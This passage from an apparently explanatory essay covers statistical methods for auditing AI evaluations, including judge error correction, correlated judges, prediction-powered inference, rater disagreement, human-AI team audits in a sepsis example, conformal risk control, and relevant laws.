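The catalogue study broke the last of these rules. Its labelling form showed the AI judge's verdict to the people whose labels were meant to test the judge, which draws their answers towards the verdict, as acknowledged in the paper. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95% checks 2,000 outputs, of which 100 are failures. If people who see its verdicts accept a fifth of its mistakes, the judge will appear to have a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 96%. Correcting the failure rate with those figures will give 5.7%, when the true rate is 5%.

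A model's style is still visible when its name is hidden, and auditors may still judge some models more consistently than others. In *Evaluation of large language model responses to patient questions*, two blinded reviewers rated answers about blood-thinning drugs. Their agreement on whether answers were complete, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.31 for ChatGPT-4.5 and 0.74 for Gemini Pro 2.5. This is another reason to estimate error rates separately for each model.

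### Learning error rates from repeated ratings

When nobody knows the right answers, an auditor's error rates can sometimes be inferred from how often auditors agree. Dawid and Skene published a method for this in 1979. It alternates between estimating which outputs are failures and estimating how good each auditor is:

1. Start by setting each output's probability of being a failure to the share of auditors who flagged it.
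2. Treat those probabilities as correct and calculate the overall failure rate and each auditor's sensitivity and specificity. An output with a 70% probability counts as 0.7 of a failure and 0.3 of an acceptable output.
3. Treat those rates as correct and recalculate each output's probability with Bayes' rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, if *x*ᵢⱼ is auditor *j*'s verdict on output *i*, the probability that the output is a failure is

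$$T_i = \frac{\pi \prod_j P(x_{ij} \mid \text{failure})}{\pi \prod_j P(x_{ij} \mid \text{failure}) + (1-\pi) \prod_j P(x_{ij} \mid \text{acceptable})}$$

Suppose the current failure rate is 10%. Ana has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, while Ben and Carl each have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80%. If only Ana flags an output, the numerator is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0144, the second term of the denominator is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0288, and the probability of failure is 33%. If Ben and Carl flag an output and Ana doesn't, the probability is under 10%. A majority vote would have ranked the second output as more likely to be a failure than the first.

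The method needs at least three auditors. Two auditors can give four combinations of verdicts, and the frequencies of these combinations provide only three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns: two error rates for each auditor and the failure rate. With three auditors, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns. The analyst must also assume that auditors are mostly better than chance, because the same verdicts would fit auditors who were reliably wrong.

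Multiplying the probabilities in step 3 assumes that auditors make their mistakes independently. Shared bias breaks this assumption. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are failures, half of them obvious and half hidden by confident wording. Three auditors all catch the obvious ones, miss the rest and raise no false alarms. Their verdicts are identical to those of three perfect auditors examining a system with 50 failures. However many auditors share this blind spot, Dawid and Skene's method will estimate a failure rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 100% for each auditor, when the true values are 10% and 50%.

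In practice, auditors share some mistakes but not all. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as this many independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. Dawid and Skene's method and other ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap.

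Using more accurate judges may not help. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses where one was known to be better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models raised the effective number of independent judges to 3.8 but slightly lowered the accuracy of the majority vote. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, an analyst who counted every vote as separate evidence would have declared one system significantly better when a test that counted each example once did not.

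Both studies tested AI judges, but human auditors with the same training or briefing could also share mistakes. *JABER* (2026) proposes tracking both the probability that a label is right and the probability that the judges share a bias. When all the judges agree, this method still treats shared bias as a possible explanation, but evidence from outside the group is needed to tell whether they share a bias or the label is right.

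### Correcting many cheap ratings with a few good ones

A small sample of trusted labels can provide that evidence. In prediction-powered inference, a method introduced by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023, an auditor has a cheap judge rate a large number of outputs and experts check a random sample. The difference between the two on the sample shows how far off the judge is. Fiedler writes a later version of the estimate, PPI++, in a form equivalent to

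$$\hat{\pi} = \bar{y}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\bar{x}_{\text{rest}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sample}})$$

Here *ȳ* is the failure rate according to the experts, *x̄* is the rate according to the judge, and λ controls how much the judge's ratings count. The original method sets λ to 1, while PPI++ uses the value that makes the estimate most precise.

Suppose the judge again has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, and flags 8.25% of 10,000 outputs. Experts check another 500 outputs and find 25 failures (5%), and the judge flags 42 of the same 500 (8.4%).

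| Method | Estimated failure rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 8.25% | 0.3 points, but biased |
| Experts only | 5.00% | 1.0 points |
| Both, with λ = 1 | 4.85% | 1.1 points |
| Both, with λ = 0.39 | 4.94% | 0.8 points |

With λ at 1, adding the judge makes the estimate less precise than using the experts alone, because the judge's errors add more noise than its 10,000 ratings remove. With the best λ, the judge's ratings add as much precision as about 170 extra expert labels. A judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99% would add as much as about 1,450.

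Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can more than halve the number of trusted labels needed. This limit matters most for audits of the strongest models, since there may be no better model to judge them.

Unlike the Rogan-Gladen formula, PPI++ doesn't require the judge's error rates to be the same for every model, but it usually needs new expert labels for each model. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of the true 4.8, which fell outside the interval (5.9 to 23.7). The method also treats the experts as correct. If they share a bias with the judge, their labels will differ too little from the judge's, and the correction won't remove that bias.

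### Adjusting rankings for style

Some audits have no failure rate to correct, because people only say which of two answers they prefer. Since voters on Chatbot Arena tend to favour longer and more heavily formatted answers, its operators added style to the model behind their rankings. In a version with length as the only feature of style, the probability that model A beats model B is

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)}} \qquad z = \frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}$$

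where β is each model's strength, *L* is the length of its answer, and γ measures how much length affects votes. The operators include similar terms for headings, lists and bold text, and estimate everything together from the votes.

Suppose models A and B are equally strong, but A writes 600 words where B writes 200, so *z* is 0.5. If γ is 0.8, A wins 60% of the votes. A ranking without the style term would place A ahead, while the adjusted one would rank them equal. To estimate γ, the analyst needs each model's answers to vary in length. If each model always wrote answers of one fixed length, the analyst could hardly separate the effect of length from the effect of strength.

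The objection to this adjustment is that style may be part of quality. A's answer might be longer because it warns about a dangerous drug interaction that B left out. The model would attribute some of A's votes to length, and A would lose credit for the warning. Formatting can be useful too, since a numbered list makes instructions easier to follow. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed studies in which people rated health-care chatbots, and found that 20 of the 45 studies on public health rated how understandable the answers were.

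An adjusted ranking estimates which model would win if the answers had the same length and formatting. This helps an auditor who suspects that a developer has padded its answers to win votes, but it is less useful to someone choosing a chatbot to write leaflets for patients. To help separate padding from content, editors could shorten A's answers without removing any information, and voters who hadn't seen the originals could compare the edited answers with B's. If A still won 60% of the time, the extra length of its original answers would not explain its wins.

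### When disagreement isn't error

Correcting an auditor's errors requires a right answer to compare her judgments with, and some questions, such as whether a joke is harmful, may not have one. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), people judged whether AI agents had revealed too much personal information or left out something important. The paper notes that judgments about revealing too much reflect human values, and that the threshold for counting something as an important omission varies even among careful raters.

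Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the DICES dataset to study disagreement about chatbot safety. For one part, more than 100 people from different backgrounds each rated the same 350 conversations. The dataset keeps every rating with the rater's demographic details, so researchers can see how the raters' opinions differ.

A single verdict can hide disagreement between groups. Suppose 100 people rate a conversation, 80 from one group and 20 from another. If 10% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller group consider it harmful, only 22 people flag it, so it passes a majority vote. Dawid and Skene's method could make this worse. If the smaller group often disagreed with the larger one, the method would assign low accuracy to the smaller group's members and give their votes less weight.

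An auditor can look for signs of whether a disagreement comes from error or from different values. If two people disagree about whether a dose exceeds the legal limit, one of them is wrong. If someone gives different verdicts on the same conversation a week apart, at least some of the variation is noise. A difference between groups that recurs across many conversations is unlikely to be noise, but it could come from different values or from one group misunderstanding the instructions. The auditor should therefore also ask people for their reasons.

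When raters disagree about values, the auditor can report the share of each group that objects. The raters' accuracy then matters less than whether they represent the people affected. Estimating these shares precisely takes many raters. If 14 of 20 raters from a group object, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the whole group that objects runs from 46% to 88%.

Some apparent errors by AI judges may also be legitimate disagreements. Kohli counted a judge as wrong whenever it differed from the majority of 100 people, but drew a third of the examples from those on which people disagreed most. On such examples, a judge could be counted as wrong for giving the answer that 45 of the 100 people favoured.

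### What health-care studies do

Ordinary practice in health-care research is far from these methods. The review of chatbot reliability by Yang and colleagues covered 71 studies published up to July 2025. It doesn't count how many studies measured agreement between raters, but it does record who the raters were.

In 22 of the 71 studies, only one or two people rated the answers. Agreement can't be measured with one rater, and two are too few for Dawid and Skene's method. Most panels had five members or fewer, usually clinicians from a single specialty, who may share blind spots. Five studies didn't define the qualities they rated. The limitation researchers mentioned most often was their raters' subjectivity.

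Averaging scores from more raters would reduce noise. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five people rated answers about kidney disease. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of a single person's empathy rating was 0.55, while that of the five-person average was 0.86.

Agreement statistics also need careful reading when failures are rare. In *The Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Model*, three reviewers checked 250 answers about recovery from surgery, and all three agreed on 245. Yet their kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.61, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.86. Almost all the answers were acceptable, so the reviewers would have agreed about 97% of the time by chance. The 250 answers contain too few failures to show how well the reviewers can recognise one.

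Safety can be especially hard to agree on. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, four clinicians in Nigeria rated replies that health workers had written with and without GPT's help. The clinicians' agreement (kappa) on completeness was 0.71 for replies written with GPT and 0.66 for those written without it, but on safety it was 0.50 and 0.44, the lowest of any quality they rated. They may have missed dangers or disagreed about how much risk is acceptable. The researchers could find out which by having them rate some replies with known dangers and explain their ratings of the rest.

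## Should an audit judge the model, the team or both?

An auditor who has corrected for her own errors still has to decide whose failures to count. Suppose a hospital uses a tool that gives each patient a risk score for sepsis and warns the doctor when the score passes a threshold. After a year, new doctors replace most of the old ones, but the tool and the mix of patients stay the same. Each year the auditor reviews 200 patients who had sepsis and counts a miss whenever a doctor failed to treat one in time.

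| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the tool warned about | 192 | 192 |
| Warnings the doctors ignored | 2 | 19 |
| Patients without a warning whom the doctors missed | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Patients the team missed | 6 (3%) | 25 (12.5%) |

### Three audits of one hospital

An auditor who tests only the tool will report both times that it warns about 96% of patients with sepsis. The best argument for this audit is that anyone with the tool and the test cases can repeat it and get the same answer. It also makes responsibility clear, because the developer controls the tool. If the figure fell to 80%, the hospital would know to ask the developer for a repair, and could test the repair on the same cases. Other hospitals with similar patients could use the result too, whatever their doctors are like.

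But in the second year the team misses four times as many patients, and the auditor of the tool has nothing to report. Improving the tool might not help either. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites a user study by Bansal and colleagues in which a better model made the team worse. Testing the doctors separately as well wouldn't solve the problem. The paper also cites a theorem by Kenny Peng, Nikhil Garg and Jon Kleinberg about combining two predictors whose probabilities are accurate on average. Apart from trivial rules, such as always following the same predictor, no fixed rule for combining them guarantees a result at least as good as the worse of the two. Good separate audits of the tool and the doctors therefore don't replace an audit of the team.

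The argument for auditing the team is that patients experience its decisions, not the tool's warnings. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that the model's uncertainty and the person's combine, so auditors should measure the risk of their joint behaviour. They want auditors to monitor that risk continuously and intervene when it exceeds an acceptable level. In this hospital, with about 17 sepsis patients a month, expected misses would rise from 0.5 to 2 a month. An auditor would eventually notice, but might need several months to rule out bad luck.

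A case from Michigan shows why the team's absolute results matter. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a system that the state's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud. A later audit found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, as were 44% of those made after a person reviewed the case. The reviewed cases may have been different, so the gap doesn't measure how much the reviewers helped. But even if they helped a lot, nearly half of the team's accusations were still wrong.

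The weakness of a team audit is that the hospital learns it has a problem but not what to fix. Vadlamani and colleagues would call an audit a success if developers use its findings to produce a model that passes. That definition works when the model is at fault, but here everything except the model has changed.

Auditing both the model and the team solves part of this problem. In the log, 17 of the 19 additional misses came after a warning, so the hospital should first find out how the new doctors treat warnings. The doctors may not be to blame, though. Perhaps most warnings are false alarms, and the previous doctors had learned which ones to take seriously.

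Crootof and colleagues give an example of the nearest person being blamed. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. Its new navigation system had been unreliable, so the captain used it in manual mode, without knowing that this switched off some safeguards. Control of the steering then moved between stations, and the notice showing which station had control was too small for the helmsmen to notice. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

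An auditor who traces a failure to a person's decision should also ask what that person knew and was free to do. Crootof and colleagues describe doctors who must consult an algorithm's score before prescribing opioids. The developer insists that the score doesn't replace a doctor's judgment, but a doctor who overrules it risks prosecution for overprescribing. A log would show the doctor agreeing with the algorithm, so an auditor could easily mistake fear of prosecution for automation bias.

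The third audit is worth the effort for this hospital, since the first would miss the problem and the second wouldn't locate it. But it needs the most data, often from two organisations. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often don't know how customers use their models unless the customers tell them. Customers may be unable to share their logs, which contain personal data.

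### What is the person there to do?

So far the doctor's job has been to help catch sepsis. Crootof and colleagues point out that lawmakers often require a person in the loop without saying what the person is for. They list nine possible roles:

- correcting the system's mistakes
- keeping things running, or stopping them, when the system fails
- giving reasons for decisions
- protecting the dignity of the people affected
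- taking responsibility
- showing that somebody has done something about the risks
- slowing the system down
- preserving a job
- helping users deal with the system

Only some of these roles are meant to make the team more accurate, so an auditor who measures accuracy may be testing for something nobody intended. If a bank employs someone to explain loan decisions, that person needs to understand the decisions but doesn't need the power to change them, so the auditor should check the explanations. Someone employed to correct errors does need that power, and the auditor should count how many errors they correct and how many they introduce. It is fair to hold a person responsible only if they have the authority, information and time to decide, which an auditor can check without measuring accuracy.

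Roles can also conflict. Keeping a driver in an automated truck protects the driver's job, but if the driver makes the truck less safe, everyone else on the road faces more danger. An auditor can report both effects but can't decide how to weigh them.

Once the role is clear, the choice of audit often follows. Crootof and colleagues consider a regulator who wants police officers to catch a facial recognition system's mistakes before they lead to false arrests. They suggest the regulator might set a minimum accuracy for the system and also require tests of whether people can intervene successfully, which would mean auditing both the model and the team.

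### What would a guarantee for the team require?

Vadlamani and colleagues treat an audit as a problem of controlling risk. They point to methods including conformal risk control, a way of choosing a system's setting so that the expected loss on the next case stays within a target. They don't derive such a guarantee for a human-AI team, but the method lets us see what one would require.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with *n* past cases whose losses are known at every setting. In the hospital, the loss is 1 if the team misses a patient and 0 if it doesn't, and a stricter setting is a lower threshold, which produces more warnings. If *B* is the maximum loss and α is the target, the rule picks the least strict setting at which

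$$\frac{\text{total loss on the } n \text{ past cases} + B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 6 misses among 200 patients, this is (6 + 1)/(200 + 1), or about 3.5%. The calculation counts the next patient as a miss, which adds 1 to both numbers. The setting would meet a target of 3.5% but not one of 3%, although the team missed exactly 3% of the past patients.

The proof shows what each assumption does:

1. Put the next patient together with the 200 past ones. If the 201 cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the next patient is equally likely to be any of them.
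2. Imagine knowing all 201 outcomes and choosing the least strict setting at which the average loss is within the target. The next patient's expected loss at that setting is then within the target too.
3. The rule doesn't know the next outcome and assumes the worst, so it chooses a setting at least as strict as that one.
4. If a stricter setting never increases anyone's loss, the next patient's expected loss is still within the target.

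As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the guarantee averages over the past cases as well as the next one. A particular hospital can therefore be unlucky in its 200 patients. If the threshold can be finely adjusted, about one in eight calibrations with a 3.5% target would produce a threshold whose long-run failure rate is above 5%.

Step 1 fails when the doctors change. The hospital calibrated its setting on the first year's staff, so the formula still gives 3.5% while the team misses 12.5% of patients. The same thing could happen without new staff if habituation, described earlier, changes how the doctors use the tool. An auditor can reweight past cases to reflect a new mix of patients, but this won't show how new doctors respond to them. Recalibrating would take another 200 sepsis patients, or about a year.

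A guarantee for the tool alone would still hold after the change of staff. The tool failed to warn about 8 of the 200 patients, which gives a guaranteed miss rate of 9/201, or 4.5%. That figure holds for future patients as long as they resemble past ones. This is an advantage of auditing the model, even though the guarantee covers only warnings, not treatment.

### When more warnings cause more misses

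Step 4 can fail even if the doctors stay the same. Suppose the hospital had tried three thresholds in the first year, each with 200 similar sepsis patients.

| Threshold | Patients without a warning | Warnings ignored | Missed without a warning | Patients the team missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (few warnings) | 40 | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Medium | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Low (many warnings) | 2 | 20 | 1 | 21 |

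Lowering the threshold always reduces the number of sepsis patients the model misses. The team's misses, however, fall from 22 to 6 and then rise to 21, because doctors who get too many false alarms start to ignore real ones. Crootof and colleagues describe this alert fatigue as well documented in medicine. A hospital that chose the low threshold to be safe would miss about as many patients as one that chose the high threshold.

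Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when losses don't fall steadily, their rule can produce an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target. Their remedy is to count each case at its worst loss for the chosen setting or any stricter one. At the medium threshold, the hospital would count every patient the team would miss at either the medium or the low threshold. That is 21 to 27 patients, depending on the overlap, so the formula gives 10.9% to 13.9% instead of 3.5%. The remedy is safe, but they acknowledge that it is useful only when losses fall almost steadily.

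*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with adjusting the average loss instead of each case's loss. Adjusting the average would give the hospital 10.5%, but this version leaves out the allowance for having a limited number of cases.

The theorem also requires a strictest setting at which no case's loss exceeds the target. The tool could meet this requirement by warning about every patient, but the team doesn't meet it at any of the three thresholds. The hospital could rule out the low threshold before collecting any data and, as its strictest setting, give everyone a blood test and automatically treat those who test positive. If the test missed nobody, the figure for the medium threshold would return to 3.5%.

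The rule is also hard to apply in practice, because it requires each patient's outcome at several thresholds. The auditor can work out from stored scores which patients the tool would have warned about at any threshold, but not what the doctors would have done with those warnings. To find out, she would have to run an experiment at those thresholds, and even then she would see each patient's outcome at only one of them.

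Researchers are working on losses that don't fall steadily. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) deals with them in systems where the setting governs which actions are taken. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two parts. In the first, steadily falling losses make the chosen setting stable, roughly meaning that adding or removing one case hardly matters. In the second, that stability controls the risk. A team might therefore get a guarantee by showing stability directly. This would help with alert fatigue, but stability on last year's cases is weak evidence of what will happen with new doctors.

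### What if the person isn't calibrated?

Theoretical results about teams also depend on assumptions about how people form judgments. Nalisnick and colleagues assume that the person is calibrated, meaning that among cases that look the same to her, her probability for each answer matches how often that answer is right. They also assume that she gives a single answer, drawn at random according to those probabilities, instead of reporting them. If 30% of the patients who look equally ill to her have sepsis, she says "sepsis" for about 30% of them.

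Suppose the tool gives 200 patients each a 20% risk of sepsis. The doctor thinks 100 of them look well, and 10% of those have sepsis. The other 100 look ill to the doctor, and 30% of those have it. A second program combines the tool's score with the doctor's answer.

| | Calibrated doctor | Doctor who flags everyone who looks ill |
|---|---|---|
| Says "sepsis" for patients who look well | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
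| Says "sepsis" for patients who look ill | 30 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Share of flagged patients who have sepsis | 25% | 30% |

With the calibrated doctor, the program gives all 40 flagged patients a 25% risk, which is right on average but too high for those who look well and too low for those who look ill. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this happens quite generally, because a single answer discards much of what the person knows.

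The second doctor isn't calibrated, since she says "sepsis" every time for patients with a 30% risk. But this is sensible if missing sepsis is much worse than a false alarm. The program also now gets both groups right. The theorem doesn't apply to her, because it covers only people who could give the same answer in both groups. An auditor who applied it to cautious doctors would expect a problem that those doctors don't have.

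Now suppose her replacement flags all 200 patients. Only 20% of them have sepsis, but the program still reports 30%, because it learned what "sepsis" meant from the previous doctor.

Nalisnick and colleagues offer no remedy for people who aren't calibrated, but they did test one relevant prediction on simulated experts diagnosing skin lesions. They predicted that the best-calibrated model would make the best team only when the expert relied on information the model lacked. The pattern held in 55 of 56 comparisons when they made the experts err at random or lean towards one diagnosis, which is reassuring about steady biases. But each expert had the same flaw in the test as in the data used to set up the combination, so the experiment doesn't cover a bias that changes, as the one at the hospital did.

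### What do laws and official guidance examine?

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, mostly concerns the model. Employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, or gives them a score above the median. The law sets no pass mark. If a recruiter later rejects more people from one group, as in the four-fifths example, an audit of the tool's selections won't show it.

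Whether the law requires an audit also depends on how people use the tool. The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A tool that a recruiter treats as one minor factor among several therefore doesn't need an audit, even if it influences her more than she realises.

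The EU's AI Act focuses more on the person. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft because it made nobody responsible for the person and the system together. Under that draft, organisations using a system only had to follow the developer's instructions, and had no duty of their own to train overseers or give them authority.

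The final Act, adopted in 2024, partly fixes this. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These are conditions for good oversight, but the two articles set no limit on how often the overseer and the system may fail together. When Crootof and colleagues reviewed the draft, they asked how anyone would verify that the overseer was achieving the law's aims, and that question still applies to the final Act.

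The duties aren't yet in force for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The report by Rao and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in March 2026, comes closest to treating the team as something to measure. It draws on three workshops and 87 papers, and divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Human-factors monitoring measures how people and the system interact.

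The report documents problems but imposes no duties. Relative to other topics, human factors came up more often among workshop participants than in the published papers, and Rao and colleagues think this may mean researchers have neglected human factors. Participants also complained that they had no trusted standards for monitoring and often didn't know what to measure. For now, a hospital that wanted to audit its doctors and its sepsis tool together would have to write most of the test itself.
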